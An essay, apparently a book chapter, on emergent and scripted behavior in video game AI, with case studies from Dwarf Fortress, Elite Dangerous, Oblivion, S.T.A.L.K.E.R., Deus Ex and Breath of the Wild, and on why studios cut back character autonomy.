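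Adams calls the deaths a bug, meaning that he didn't want them. They were also emergent, a term that describes how they came about. Players had their own preferences, and one of the bug tracker's managers found the cats' drunken brawls funny but could have done without "the cat massacre".

Players on the tracker worked out much of the chain. Within two days, one suggested that the cats were licking off spilled alcohol. Another found the line in the cats' cleaning behavior that passed on the effects of anything they swallowed, and a third asked whether a lick counted as an entire serving. On 8 December, Adams wrote that the effect had been like the cat drinking a whole mug of beer, and that he had reduced it.

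### The superweapons of *Elite Dangerous*

In May 2016, the studio Frontier released an update to its online spaceship game *Elite Dangerous* that introduced modified weapons, gave some to computer-controlled ships and made those ships better fighters. Eurogamer's *Elite* (2016) reports that even experienced players became afraid to fly anything but a combat ship or a very fast one. Frontier took nearly all the modified weapons away from the computer-controlled ships while it investigated.

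In Frontier's *NPC AI update*, community manager Zac Antonaci blamed a networking issue that "allowed the NPC AI to merge weapon stats and abilities". One result was a railgun that fired as fast as a pulse laser. Antonaci joked that the AI hadn't become sentient, but his wording made it sound as if the AI had done the merging.

Journalists made stronger claims. Futurism's *Is Skynet Real?* said the AI had "found an opportunity to create super-weapons for itself", and PC Gamer's *Elite Dangerous patch stops AI developing WMDs* said it was building entirely new weapons. Kotaku UK's *Elite's AI Created Super Weapons and Started Hunting Players. Skynet is Here* (2016) made the claim in its headline.

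The programmer Mark Allen gave the real explanation in a thread on Frontier's forum, *2.1 Discussion on AI weapon spam "rate of fire" bug*. Each weapon has a record of 40 to 50 values, such as its range and rate of fire, and is linked to that record by a pointer, a stored memory address. Before the update, the pointer led only to data loaded from the game's files. Allen changed it so it could also lead to a record built from a basic weapon plus its modifications.

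In multiplayer games, one player's machine controls each computer-driven ship and may have to pass control to another player's machine. During some of these transfers, a weapon's pointer led to the wrong record because of performance optimizations and Allen's misunderstanding of a networking function.

In Allen's example, a stray pointer linked a railgun to the record of a slugshot, a weapon that fires 12 projectiles at once. The program used this record to determine when the railgun fired, how much power it drew, how much heat it generated and how many shots it fired. But the part of the program that produced the shots didn't use the stray pointer and still treated the weapon as a railgun. The ship therefore fired 12 railgun projectiles with the power use and heat of a slugshot.

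Allen also saw a huge plasma accelerator firing on every frame because it had the record of a beam laser. At 60 frames a second, that is 60 shots a second. In such cases, the extra shots were usually only visual and did no damage.

This case fails the first question. The weapons read the records of other weapons when each should have read its own, and the AI did not design anything. Several parts of the program had to interact to cause this fault, so interaction alone isn't enough to make a surprise emergent.

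Players still had reasons to suspect the AI. The update had deliberately made it more dangerous, and only its ships had the strange weapons. Allen explained that AI ships and players follow the same combat rules, but that a player's own ship never moves to another machine. The bug's frequency depended on how many modified weapons were in the session, so taking them away from the AI made the problem rarer, which could have looked like confirmation that the AI was at fault.

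### Why the checks missed it

A stray pointer often leads to meaningless data, and the program then crashes or fails one of its internal checks. Allen's pointer always led to a valid weapon record, so the game's checks could not catch the error. In a summary filed in the AI Incident Database, the gaming site MassivelyOP blamed the absence of the usual checks, but Allen's more precise account is that the game had them.

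Checking for strange values wouldn't have helped either, since the game allows almost any combination. Allen pointed out that setting a pulse laser to fire 12 rounds per shot would make a perfectly legal laser shotgun. To catch the bug, a check had to compare the record with the weapon using it. If w is a weapon, d is the record it reads, and D is the set of all valid records, the checks could confirm that

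d ∈ D,

when the program also needed

d = record(w).

If a session contains 100 different records, all 100 satisfy the first condition, but only one satisfies the second.

The cats had a similar problem. A mug is a reasonable amount of beer and a cat is a valid creature, but no rule connected the amount a cat swallowed to the amount on its paws. Someone testing each rule separately could easily have approved all four. Even a program with 100 rules has about 3.9 million groups of four, so a developer can't check them all by hand and needs other ways to find such faults.

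Ordinary play may also miss the combinations that cause a bug. Adams said he plays too little to notice something like cats walking through a bar. Some *Elite* players had tested the update in solo mode, where a ship never changes machines. Others had fought plenty of computer-controlled ships in the shared game without noticing the bug, though it is unclear whether it existed then.

In both cases, people also looked for a character who had made a decision. In *Tavern Keepers Serve Drinks to Animals potentially causing inebriation and death*, PDF Urist Master (2015) blamed the tavern keepers for failing to distinguish animals from people. The AI Incident Database lists the *Elite* story as "Game AI System Produces Imbalanced Game", so anyone who counts its AI failures by title will include a networking error. Two cases can't show how common such mistakes are, but they are a good reason to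 find the cause of surprising behavior before crediting or blaming the AI.

### The case for emergence

Surprises like these are part of the appeal of *Dwarf Fortress*. Kotaku's *The Eight Best Dwarf Fortress Stories We've Seen* describes how players write up their disasters as stories. Adams designs the game to give players something to tell their friends. He told PC Gamer that he and his collaborators write a short fantasy story, work out what makes it interesting, and pick perhaps five or ten features that would let something like it happen in play. In Gamasutra's *Q&A*, he called the dwarves' independence a major source of emergent stories.

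Adams told PC Gamer that he usually builds the connections between systems by hand, and that the cats were one of the cases where systems happened to connect. He also told Gamasutra that his own memorable stories are all bugs, and therefore "fundamentally uninteresting from an emergence standpoint". That judgment seems too strict for the cats, since most of their story came from rules working as he intended.

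Players enjoy errors too, so their enjoyment can't show whether a behavior is emergent. Several people on Frontier's forum asked if they could have the hybrid weapons, and Allen admitted that part of him loved them. But the bug had also destroyed ships that players had spent many hours earning, and Frontier refunded the insurance costs.

Whether players see odd behavior as a bug also depends on the character. In PC Gamer's *Dwarf Fortress dwarves are 'more human than human,' creator says*, Adams said that players expect dwarves to be stubborn and dramatic, so even buggy behavior often suits them, and that the same behavior wouldn't work with elves. A dwarf who walks through poisonous gas because it's the shortest way to dinner seems in character, but most players would probably report a bug if a guard in a stealth game did the same.

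## Autonomy cut back in Oblivion and S.T.A.L.K.E.R.

Players of *Dwarf Fortress* expect their colonies to fail, so a stubborn dwarf rarely spoils the game. In a game with a written story, a character who wanders off or dies at the wrong moment can make the story impossible to finish. Two studios faced this problem at about the same time. The American studio Bethesda was making the fantasy role-playing game *The Elder Scrolls IV: Oblivion* (2006), and the Ukrainian studio GSC Game World was making *S.T.A.L.K.E.R.: Shadow of Chernobyl* (2007), a shooter set in the Zone, a dangerous region around the ruined Chernobyl power station. Both studios wanted their characters to pursue their own goals, and both reduced that independence before release.

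### What *Oblivion* promised and what it did

The characters in Bethesda's *Oblivion* run on a system called Radiant AI. According to The Escapist, they have needs, such as hunger and sleep, and decide how to meet them. The Escapist contrasts them with Vodunius Nuccius, a man in Bethesda's previous game, *Morrowind*, who walks back and forth near his house and never goes inside. Todd Howard, who led *Oblivion*'s development, said other games had to script each character individually, while Bethesda could give characters goals and a system that "allows them to think on their own and complete the task".

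The blogger Paavo, in a 2025 essay on Radiant AI, describes a more modest system, in which characters have no needs and do no planning. Each character has an ordered list of AI packages, and the game runs the first one that currently applies. A package is one instruction, such as eat, sleep, travel or wander, with a place and perhaps some conditions. A schedule can also limit it to certain hours or days.

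A shopkeeper's list of packages might include sleeping at home from ten at night, eating at the inn from noon to two, and standing behind the counter the rest of the time. The shopkeeper eats at noon because the eating package starts then. Unlike a Sim, a shopkeeper doesn't get hungrier after missing a meal. The program follows a fixed procedure for finding food rather than searching for a sequence of actions that leads to a meal, as the planner in *F.E.A.R.* might.

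Characters were also made less orderly by a number called responsibility, which governs how readily each one breaks the law. If the only food within reach belongs to somebody else, a character with low responsibility may steal it, while one with high responsibility leaves it alone. If a character with low responsibility and an eating package is in the same room as a watchful guard, its attempt to eat can lead to a sword fight that nobody scripted.

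Howard's "goals" is therefore a fair word for packages, if a generous one. "Think on their own" is much harder to defend.

### Three famous stories

Radiant AI owes much of its reputation to stories about what the characters did during development. The evidence for them varies a great deal.

The best-attested story comes from Emil Pagliarulo, a designer on Oblivion, who is quoted in GamesBeat's *Dimming the Radiant AI in Oblivion*. In one quest, the player can meet a shady merchant who sells a drug called skooma. During testing, the merchant kept turning up dead because characters from the local skooma den had run out and were killing him for his supply. This is one person's account of an unfinished version of the game, but it fits the way the system works. The addicts only needed an instruction to get skooma and a responsibility score low enough to take it by force. If that is how it happened,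 the murder was emergent in the narrow sense, because each rule worked as written and none of them was about killing merchants.

A second story concerns the Skull of Corruption, a magic staff that creates a hostile copy of its target. A tester supposedly dropped it on the ground, and a nearby character picked it up and used it on the player. The copy then attacked everyone in sight. Paavo classes the behavior as reproducible, which makes it stronger evidence than any recollection. But it doesn't require much intelligence, because a character that picks up weapons and uses them in fights will sometimes pick up a harmful one like this.

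The most elaborate story is about a guard who gets hungry on duty and goes into the forest to hunt. The other guards leave to arrest him, and the townspeople notice that the shops are unguarded and loot them all. Paavo found no source for the story and considers it implausible. The released characters had no hunger that could build up during a shift. The townspeople would also have had to realize that the guards' absence made theft safe, and a list of packages gives them no way to make that inference. An early version of the game might have worked differently, but that claim would need evidence.

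People often tell the three stories together, as though they were equally reliable. The hungry guard probably survives because it is the best story.

### Toning down the characters

Pagliarulo said that in some cases the developers had to "consciously tone down" the characters' behavior. He said the results were often funny and amazing but sometimes so unexpected that they broke quests, and that designers need some control over the situations they create.

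GamesBeat's critic, who had played for more than 200 hours, found almost none of this behavior left in the finished game. The characters seemed "lobotomized", and the only unusual behavior the critic could readily recall was two archers fighting to the death in a forest.

Both may be right, because most of the behavior depends on settings, not the underlying code. A designer can save the merchant by giving the addicts their own skooma or by raising their responsibility setting. The system can still produce a murder, but these characters no longer have a reason to commit one. After enough such fixes, characters rarely do anything unexpected, even if nobody has removed any code.

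Bethesda had good reason to make many of them. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that every character has a 1 in 10,000 chance each day of dying in some quarrel that nobody planned, and that a quest depends on five particular characters. By the hundredth day, the chance that at least one of the five is dead is

1 − (1 − 0.0001)^(5 × 100) ≈ 4.9%.

With 100 such quests, each with its own five characters, about five would be impossible to finish. A player would rarely see one of these deaths, but would very likely notice a broken quest.

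Bethesda also dropped the idea of characters stealing from the player. A player who came home to find a sword missing wouldn't know who took it or why, and could easily mistake the loss for a bug. A theft the player saw in the street might have made a good scene.

### Fewer schedules in later games

Bethesda kept using Radiant AI, but gave its characters fewer daily routines. Paavo counted the packages in three games and the share of them that had a schedule. The last column follows from the other two:

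| Game | Packages | With a schedule | Scheduled packages |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Oblivion* (2006) | about 7,200 | about half | about 3,600 |
| *Skyrim* (2011) | about 6,000 | 25% | about 1,500 |
| *Starfield* (2023) | about 3,500 | 6% | about 210 |

The total fell by half, while the number of scheduled packages fell by 94 percent. These counts are a rough measure because many characters can share one package, a package in a newer game may do more than one in an older game, and a game set across many planets doesn't need the same routines as one set in a few towns. But a drop this large is unlikely to come only from differences in how the games divide behavior into packages.

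Bruce Nesmith, *Skyrim*'s lead designer, disputes the idea that Radiant AI declined. In FRVR's *Elder Scrolls designer explains that Radiant AI is an “enormous” investment* (2025), he said that the system was deeper and more common in *Skyrim*, and that players noticed it less because it ran more smoothly. He admitted that he was making the claim "with or without evidence". People remember *Oblivion* for its quirks, and Nesmith gives the example of a serious conversation in a temple, during which a guard ran past shouting "You can't get away with that!" and chased a deer out of the door.

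Both accounts can be true if Bethesda shifted its effort to work that a count of schedules doesn't measure. Nesmith's account of the planning, in PC Gamer's *Skyrim's version of Radiant AI*, supports this reading. Howard drew a napkin sketch of a hero surrounded by houses and monsters. He explained that the player acted on these things in *Morrowind*, and that they began to act on each other a little in *Oblivion*. In *Skyrim*, he wanted them to respond to the player as well.

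Nesmith and a colleague listed about 30 actions for the game to detect, such as stealing an item or entering a new place, and nearly all of them made it into the release. When one occurs, the game checks a list of possible quests and starts one if its conditions are met. If the player kills someone, for instance, the game can send one of the victim's relatives to take revenge. Howard liked this but asked whether the designers had any ideas that didn't involve murder.

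A designer writes the revenge quest in advance, and the game selects who will carry it out and when. It gives the relative a motive only when the quest requires one. This is much easier to control than simulating two thousand separate lives, and the player sees nearly everything that happens. Some older-style surprises still remained. Nesmith said that an enemy in *Skyrim* looking for a better weapon would sometimes run to the treasure chest the player was about to claim, take the weapon and attack with it.

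### Two levels of detail in *S.T.A.L.K.E.R.*

GSC Game World called its system A-Life, short for artificial life. Stalkers are people who roam the Zone looking for valuable objects called artifacts. They fight mutants and each other, and they move around whether or not the player is there. Champandard and Kumar (2008) interviewed Dmitriy Iassenev, who built the system.

No computer of the time could have run every character in full, so Iassenev used two kinds of simulation. Characters near the player, usually within about 150 meters, were "online" and behaved in full detail. Designers could change this distance. Characters farther away were "offline", which meant they played no animations or sounds, didn't actively manage their belongings, and traveled along a rough map of connected points instead of a smooth path. Iassenev compared this to level of detail in graphics, where a program draws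 a distant tree with fewer shapes than a near one.

Offline characters could still meet. Enemies took turns, and a formula with a random factor determined the result. One might be killed or run away, or they might never notice each other. Friendly or neutral stalkers traded. The game reported an event to the player as news if another character could have seen it or its aftermath, since the player otherwise wouldn't know about it.

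The savings depend on the size of the detailed area, which grows with the square of its radius. A circle with a radius of 150 meters covers

π × 150² ≈ 70,700 square meters.

With one character for every 2,000 square meters (an invented figure), the game has to simulate about 35 characters in full. A radius of 300 meters would raise that to about 141, and a radius of 75 meters would lower it to about 9. But a player with a rifle scope can see well beyond 75 meters and will notice if people suddenly appear there.

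The boundary also gives developers more to tune and more ways to make mistakes. Suppose the stealth guard with the thirty-second rule were in the Zone, and the player sprinted out of range twenty seconds into the chase. Unless the coarse simulation records the remaining ten seconds, the guard may forget the chase at once or resume it an hour later when the player returns. Fights pose a similar problem. Iassenev loved watching a lone stalker run from cover to cover while six dogs attacked, sometimes dying quickly and sometimes killing them all. A formula can reproduce how often the stalker wins, but only if someone tunes it to match.

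### From dealers to smart terrains

In early versions of S.T.A.L.K.E.R., every character had the same ultimate goal as the player, to uncover the mystery of the Zone. To get closer to it, a stalker took a job from a dealer, which was always to bring back an artifact. The stalker walked to the right area, searched, fought whatever it met on the way, returned to the dealer and asked for another job. Iassenev once followed a stalker through this whole cycle, from one level to another and back, and named it as one of the things he was happiest with, but it didn't make it into the released game.

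GSC replaced the dealers with "smart terrains", locations that give out tasks. A stalker picked up a job from a smart terrain and walked there, and the location then controlled the stalker for a while. This produced the game's faction bases and groups of men around campfires. In GamesRadar+'s *S.T.A.L.K.E.R., part two*, Oleg Yavorsky of GSC described how A-Life filled a camp by calling in passing stalkers and giving them roles such as commander, guard and guitar player. If some died, the system divided their jobs among the rest, and if too few were left, it looked for new arrivals.

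This gives designers much more control but makes the characters less autonomous. Designers can't predict which stalker will end up with the guitar, but they know the camp will have a guitarist. Iassenev had wanted stalkers to have human needs and a procedure for choosing which need to satisfy. He said a location that assigns the task "sleeping" is "of course, not the same thing". A stalker that lies down because the camp has a free bed looks just like a tired one, so few players could have told the difference.

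GSC also had to keep the simulation mostly out of the written story during a first playthrough. Yavorsky said that GSC fixed how each story scene began and ended, and let the characters react freely in between. Once the player had finished a scene, A-Life took over the location and gradually filled it with new characters.

### Could the characters finish the game first?

Fans often say that the original stalkers could solve the mystery before the player did. The developers' accounts disagree about how far this got.

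Iassenev said the team planned for its characters to uncover the mystery first, or at least to collect some of the information, and also planned to add hunger, sleep and more kinds of jobs. In *S.T.A.L.K.E.R.: Clear Sky*, an interview given before the 2008 prequel of that name was released, GSC's PR director, Yavorsky, said the team had started to build characters who could complete the game and had got it "pretty much there". But he said the result was so chaotic that players wouldn't have known where to go, and some "stupid NPC" might have reached a level first and ruined the scene. The team had to disable much of the system and build the story into what remained.

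Many years later, Andrii Verpakhovskyi, a designer on the original game, told a more dramatic version in a Eurogamer interview, which VideoGamer's *Original Stalker A-Life was once so advanced that players were constantly outsmarted* repeats. He said the characters perceived the world through the same senses as the player and still kept winning, both in combat and at solving quests. He also said colleagues struggled to persuade Iassenev that, although the AI was beautiful, they should "carve out some space for the player to have fun too".

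Iassenev's account of what existed deserves the most weight, because he wrote the system and spoke only a year after release. He had every reason to boast about characters who could finish the game, but he didn't. If the early stalkers had only one kind of job, the quests they beat people at probably consisted of fetching artifacts. Yavorsky was promoting a sequel at the time, and by "pretty much there" he could have meant characters who traveled, fought and gathered information but couldn't complete the last step.

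Verpakhovskyi's memory of the fights is more believable. A program can easily beat newcomers at a shooter, so that part of the cut to A-Life was ordinary difficulty tuning and had little to do with the stalkers' autonomy.

GSC tried to restore more of the simulation in *Clear Sky*, where factions fought over the whole map. The next game dropped the war. In an interview quoted on the Giant Bomb forum under the title *rockpapershotgun interview with gsc gameworld*, Yavorsky listed the war among the features that "did not work out well" and said the team didn't have time before release to polish everything it had changed.

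### *S.T.A.L.K.E.R. 2* and its director

GSC advertised a new version, A-Life 2.0, for *S.T.A.L.K.E.R. 2: Heart of Chornobyl* (2024). After release, players complained that the Zone felt empty until enemies appeared out of nowhere and attacked them. They also found that the game's store page no longer mentioned A-Life. According to PC Gamer, the studio responded that the system was in the game but broken, and that a marketing employee had removed the term because newcomers wouldn't know it.

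The studio's chief executive, Ievgen Grygorovych, attributed the cuts to memory limits. In an interview summarized in GamesRadar+'s *Stalker 2 director says she was as shocked as anyone*, he said A-Life needed a much larger area around the player than the team had memory for. Windows Central's *STALKER 2 devs explain why A-Life is broken, pledge to patch it* adds that the cuts helped the game run smoothly on PCs and both models of Xbox, including the considerably weaker one.

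In a Q&A in Edge (2025), GSC explained that the old design no longer fitted because the first game consisted of separate, fairly small levels, while the sequel has one large map without loading screens. The team shrank the fully simulated area and put everyone outside it into a simplified "virtual" mode. It then added the A-Life Director, a program that works out which groups from nearby lairs might plausibly clash and places them at the edge of the player's view. GSC called this a "forced solution" and "not the pure emergent simulation we ultimately strive for".

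The player actually sees the director's fights, an advantage the studio didn't stress. The weakness is that the stalkers it creates have no past, unlike one who has walked from another camp and could turn up again tomorrow. Players who look closely can tell the difference.

GSC then spent two years restoring the simulation, starting with a large patch in December 2024. According to GSC Game World's *Major Patch 1.1 is here!* (2025), an overly aggressive optimization had stopped characters from existing outside the player's range. After the patch, they kept moving toward their goals, so a player who followed a stalker's route might meet him again. The patch also dealt with characters stuck halfway between the two modes and greatly extended the distance at which players could see characters.

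In 2025, DSOGaming's *STALKER 2 Update 1.5 Released, Packs Over 300 Fixes, Adds Modding Support* described characters who travel, do tasks and survive out of sight until something stops them. That November, GSC Game World's *Update 1.7* brought back fights over territory, in which factions could take over new places and lose their own, except for the main settlements. Mutants also defended their lairs.

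The larger update 2.0 followed on August 20, 2026, a date GSC Game World announced together with a story expansion. Stalkers now loot the dead even when the player isn't there. In October, update 2.1 let players raise the distance at which they can see A-Life characters, as Kicevski reported in *S.T.A.L.K.E.R. 2 Update 2.1* (2026). Gunfights also became audible from farther away.

As the simulation recovered, its characters again killed others whom the player needed, as had happened with Oblivion's skooma dealer. Patch 1.1 had to stop A-Life characters from killing three named people whom the player was supposed to meet. The notes to GSC Game World's *Update 2.0 Back to the Zone* include a fix for roaming characters who made a mission impossible to complete by killing a mutant it required. The same notes mention a lair at Rostok that could produce a huge number of characters, and two months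 later update 2.1 again had to fix mass spawning there.

The same freedom also produced the benefits. PC Gamer's reviewer enjoyed a moment in S.T.A.L.K.E.R. when a pack of wild dogs ran into a military checkpoint and killed the soldiers for him. Dogs that can do this will sometimes also kill someone the player wants alive.

### Why the studios cut

Performance is the best explanation for the state of *S.T.A.L.K.E.R. 2* at launch, since the developers repeatedly cited it and behavior returned as they optimized the game. Performance explains less about the earlier games. The first A-Life already simulated distant characters with little computation, and Iassenev didn't blame memory or speed for the change to smart terrains. He called smart terrains a simpler model but didn't say what had forced the change.

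Development time was probably a factor in all these games. GSC spent more than a year and a half on the first A-Life system alone, according to GamesRadar+'s *Bringing the Zone to life*, and Nesmith thinks other studios haven't copied Radiant AI because the investment is "enormous". These systems also need more storage, since the game must keep a record of every character it simulates and recorded speech for whatever they might do.

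That investment is harder to justify when players can't see the results. GSC wrote news items to tell players about distant events, and nearly twenty years later gave them a way to see farther. Bethesda replaced many private routines with quests that are brought to the player. Still, players do want the hidden simulation. Insider Gaming's *How STALKER 2’s Development Shifted Post-Launch*, written after update 2.0, lists deeper A-Life among their remaining requests. These players are the series' most devoted fans, though, and may not represent people who bought the game and stopped playing.

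Loss of control is the most persistent reason for cutting back autonomy. Pagliarulo and Yavorsky described the problem independently, at different studios, and it recurred in 2024 and 2026 on far more powerful machines. Faster hardware won't solve it, because a livelier simulation gives its characters more chances to interfere with the story. *Oblivion* has a crude remedy that lets designers mark a character as essential, so that it falls unconscious instead of dying. This protects the quest, but the character gets up again no matter how many times the player stabs it.

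## Simulated worlds and scripted scenes

Designers can control a game mainly through general rules or mainly through particular events. In systemic design, they write rules for whole classes of objects and characters, and situations arise when the rules interact. In a scripted scene, they fix a particular sequence of events in advance. Many games mix the two, as *Skyrim* does when a killing triggers a prewritten revenge quest. *Oblivion*'s designers broke a general rule to protect particular events when they made some characters impossible to kill.

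*Scripting Versus Emergence* (Sweetser and Wiles, 2005) explains the difference with a gun and a window. In a scripted game, the gun's code lists everything the gun can break, and a window breaks only if it is on the list. In a systemic game, the bullet has properties such as force or heat, and shared rules determine what those properties do to glass.

Suppose a game has 20 tools and 200 kinds of object. Specifying what each tool does to each object takes 4,000 entries. If the designers sort the tools into 5 kinds of damage and the objects into 10 materials, they need only 50 rules and 220 labels. A new tool then needs one label instead of up to 200 entries.

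### One locked door, built twice

Say the player has to get past a locked door with a guard in front of it. A designer could build the situation either way:

| | Scripted door | Systemic door |
|---|---|---|
| Moving the guard | Switching on one particular radio sends this guard next door for 20 seconds | Guards investigate any noise they hear |
| Opening the door | The key in the desk drawer opens this door | Keys open matching locks, and enough damage breaks wood |
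| Going around | The player can crawl through one vent | The player fits through any gap of a certain size |
| Testing | Each route, and every way a player might interrupt it | Each rule, and whether any combination traps the player or lets them skip too much |

Even this small scene has many possible states. The guard may be alive or dead, at his post or away, and calm or alarmed. The player may or may not have the key, the door may be whole or broken, and the radio may be on or off. These six facts allow 2⁶ = 64 combinations, although a few make no sense. A script written for three or four combinations can go wrong in the others.

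The blogger Shamus Young describes a similar script, in which a startled scientist runs down the hall to fetch a guard. If the player has already killed the guard, the scientist screams at a corpse for help. If the player blocks the doorway, the scientist keeps running into the player. Designers can add an exception for each case, but the exceptions cause new failures.

Young's alternative is a rule that alarmed, unarmed characters run to the nearest ally who isn't yet alarmed. The scientist may then alarm a second scientist, and each may fetch a different guard, so two guards close in from different directions, a maneuver nobody scripted. Young guesses that the general version takes at least ten times as much programming.

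General rules handle all the combinations at the door, but not always well. If the guard falls into a river with the only key, the player may be stuck. If explosives break wood, they break every wooden door, including one that must stay shut for the story to work.

### Making plans in *Deus Ex*

In a 2001 lecture, Harvey Smith, lead designer of the spy game *Deus Ex* (2000), used the term "immersive sims" for games that try to make players feel they are inside the game world and let them experiment with it. *Thief* and *Dishonored* also belong to this genre. Players of these games make their own plans, so they need to know what each tool will do.

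Some *Deus Ex* players used this knowledge to climb walls. They attached an explosive mine to a wall and hopped onto it, since it was solid enough to stand on. Then they attached a second mine higher up, hopped onto that, reached back for the first and placed it higher still. By repeating this, they could climb any wall in the game with only two mines and escape the boundaries the designers had set. The technique surprised the developers, although the players could predict each step.

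Smith called the trick undesirable and said the team might have limited the height if they had known about it, but they were also delighted by the players' ingenuity. Spector, the game's director, said in Rock Paper Shotgun's *Warren Spector on Deus Ex, 20 years on* that the game had proved "more robust than we had any right to expect" and attributed this partly to luck.

Players also found a way to open locked doors that the designers had not expected. One type of soldier exploded when he died, which was meant to discourage players from fighting him at close range. The designers had used an ordinary explosion, which damaged whatever was nearby, so players started leading these soldiers to locked doors and safes before killing them, to save lockpicks.

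In one of Smith's failures, the game alerted guards within a certain distance of any noise the player made, ignoring walls. A separate calculation, which did allow for obstacles, determined what the player could hear, so players couldn't judge from their own hearing whether a guard would notice them. They closed doors before doing something noisy, as most people would, and felt cheated when it made no difference. For the sequel, the team planned to use one model of sound for both guards and players.

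The designers also broke their own rules in one laboratory, where the plot needed an alarm to go off. They could predict the alarm perfectly, but players who had spent most of the game learning to defeat security systems could not use that knowledge to prevent it. Smith said players felt "completely robbed".

*Thief* had a more complicated model of light and sound than most games of its time, so players needed the light gem, which showed how visible they were. A detailed simulation helps players plan only if they can see or hear what it is responding to.

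Consistent rules also encourage players to try things. In PC Gamer's *The designers of Dishonored, Bioshock 2 and Deus Ex swap stories*, a designer recalls playing *Dishonored 2* without killing anyone and wondering whether he could combine his favorite sliding move with a non-lethal attack. He also considers the wall of mines a legitimate combination of the game's systems.

### Fire, wind and metal in *Breath of the Wild*

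Nintendo built a much larger game, *The Legend of Zelda: Breath of the Wild* (2017), on shared rules. Fujibayashi, Takizawa and Dohta (2017) explained how in *Change and Constant*, a talk at the Game Developers Conference. According to Thumbsticks, Fujibayashi, the director, said that earlier *Zelda* puzzles mostly used objects made for one puzzle. This let the team polish each puzzle but took a lot of resources. For the new game, he tested a small prototype with a river, some trees and no set puzzle. A player could cut down a tree and use its trunk to cross the river.

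Dohta, the technical director, described a "chemistry engine" that calculates the state of things, just as a physics engine calculates their movement. Fire, water, ice, wind and electricity are elements, while trees, rocks and the player are materials. Thumbsticks gives its three rules:

1. Elements can change materials, as when fire burns leaves.
2. Elements can change each other, as when water puts out fire.
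3. Materials can't change each other.

The third rule saves the designers a lot of work. Five elements and, say, ten materials form 105 pairs, and 45 of those pairs contain only materials. The designers can leave those 45 to the physics engine and define only the other 60.

Players can then combine effects they already understand. Wind pushes things, so a player can sail a raft by fanning the air with a giant leaf. Metal carries electricity, so players can chain metal blocks together to pass on a shock, as Tom's Guide's *How Nintendo Reinvented Zelda for Breath of the Wild* reports. Dohta said that rules based on the real world help players solve puzzles instinctively. But he also called the game's physics a set of "clever lies" that players will believe if the lies are consistent.

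Designers can mark the exceptions to a rule. In Nintendo's *Ask the Developer Vol. 9, The Legend of Zelda*, an interview about the sequel, Dohta said the team had put a lid on every jar that players couldn't break.

### A play in which one actor hasn't read the script

Scripted scenes give designers control over timing and spectacle that general rules rarely provide. Combine OverWiki's *Developer commentary/Half-Life 2* transcribes commentary that Valve's developers recorded for the game's twentieth anniversary. Bill Fletcher says the team imagined writing a play in which one actor, the player, didn't know the script. The other characters had to perform their parts while adjusting to where the player went. In one laboratory scene, the characters gently paused if the player got distracted and waited for the player to come back.

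In an early chapter, the police raid an apartment building while the player is inside. The developers wanted players to feel they had barely escaped, but also to succeed on the first try. To bring in threats ahead of and behind the player at the right moments, they placed triggers, which are invisible regions that start an event when the player enters. Many players panicked and ran in random directions, so the team kept the way forward clear and similar to the path on the floor below.

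The chase ends when the police knock the player down and an ally, Alyx, comes to the rescue. This worked for most testers. One, however, saved constantly and reloaded whenever he seemed to have failed, so each time the police hit him, he reloaded before Alyx could appear. After more than ten attempts, the developers asked him to stop. They made Alyx speak sooner and changed the fade-out from black to white. They decided against blocking reloads during the scene because a bug might have left reloading permanently disabled.

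In *Uncharted 2* (2009), the hero climbs through a wrecked train hanging off a cliff. In GamesRadar's *On Uncharted 2's 10th anniversary, its developers look back*, designer Jonathan Stein said that about 60 custom cameras trigger one after another, framed to make each action easy. The scene looks deadly but is "extremely difficult to fail". It also teaches players nearly all the climbing moves, though most don't notice that it's a tutorial.

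A designer can check a fixed sequence like this by playing it repeatedly, but a simulated one is harder to check. When Valve used physics to topple a smokestack in *Half-Life 2*, the pieces fell differently every time, and the team had to make sure the debris never completely blocked the player's way.

Scripted scenes also have drawbacks. Benson Russell, a designer on the *Uncharted* games, said the team began the third game with 10 or 12 big scenes on a board, expecting to cut some, and built almost all of them. According to VGC's *The success of Uncharted 2's set pieces had a negative impact*, he thought this damaged the story because the writer had to find reasons for the scenes, such as adding pirates to explain one set on a ship.

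Some of the best scripted levels rely on rules for the characters. In "All Ghillied Up", a mission in *Call of Duty 4* (2007), the player and a companion sneak through fields full of soldiers. Until then, the game's enemies had never needed to overlook anyone. Designer Mohammad Alavi thought players would notice instantly if he faked the soldiers' blindness. GameSpot's *CoD 4* reports that he instead wrote almost 20,000 lines of script for the level. Enemies then reacted according to the player's distance and angle. Patches of radiation still keep players on the route, but PC Gamer's *From All Ghillied Up to No Russian* notes that players can crawl past the soldiers, shoot them from afar or bring down a patrolling helicopter.

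### What each approach costs

Sweetser and Wiles compare scripting and emergence on five issues that matter to developers:

| Issue | Scripting | Emergence |
|---|---|---|
| Building and testing | Designers set up and test each event by hand | Rules need much planning and tuning, but designers can reuse objects |
| Making changes | One change may affect many separate objects | One change can correct a whole type of object |
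| Creative control | Designers control the story and its pace | Designers find it harder to tell a particular story |
| Uncertainty | Nothing unplanned happens | Unplanned behavior may help or harm the game, and testers can miss it |
| Guiding players | Designers know what players will do and can respond | Players have more options and need more feedback |

They argue that scripted worlds are harder for players to learn, because some windows break and others don't. General rules let players use what they know about real glass and fire, and give them more freedom to invent solutions.

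The comparison is useful, but it rests on developers' talks and articles, including Smith's, rather than measurements, and many of those developers favored systemic design. Two of its claims are also oversimplified. Valve's reloading tester shows that players can do things designers didn't plan for, even in a carefully scripted scene. And Sweetser and Wiles call emergent worlds "inherently consistent", but the guards in *Deus Ex* followed a general rule about sound and players still couldn't predict them.

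Sweetser and Wiles recommend a compromise, in which designers script the story and its goals and let strategies and interactions emerge within those limits. Valve did something similar with a flying gunship in *Half-Life 2*. Its flight paths make it likely that it and the player will be in the right places when it dies. If they are, a script crashes it into some cars. Otherwise it dies in the usual way. Valve's developers also watched for lucky accidents. In one playtest, a helicopter's bomb fell through a gap between pipes, and the tester enjoyed it so much that the developers scripted it to happen every time.

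Unpredictable outcomes are most welcome when they come from predictable parts, as in *Halo*'s fights. Players can then plan, and later work out what went wrong. If a grenade worked only some of the time for no visible reason, they would learn much less from losing.

The game must also be able to continue after a surprising outcome. In *Deus Ex*, climbing any wall was an exploit because the designers relied on walls to keep players inside the map. In *Breath of the Wild*, Fujibayashi made the walls climbable on purpose and gave players a way to glide back down.

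## When players exploit what they can predict

The *Deus Ex* players who climbed walls with two mines delighted the game's developers, partly because the trick took ingenuity. A trick that anyone can copy and that works everywhere is less welcome. Suppose the guards in a stealth game investigate every noise. A player who has worked this out can skip most of the game by throwing a bottle into a dark corner, knocking out the guard who comes to look, and repeating until the building is empty.

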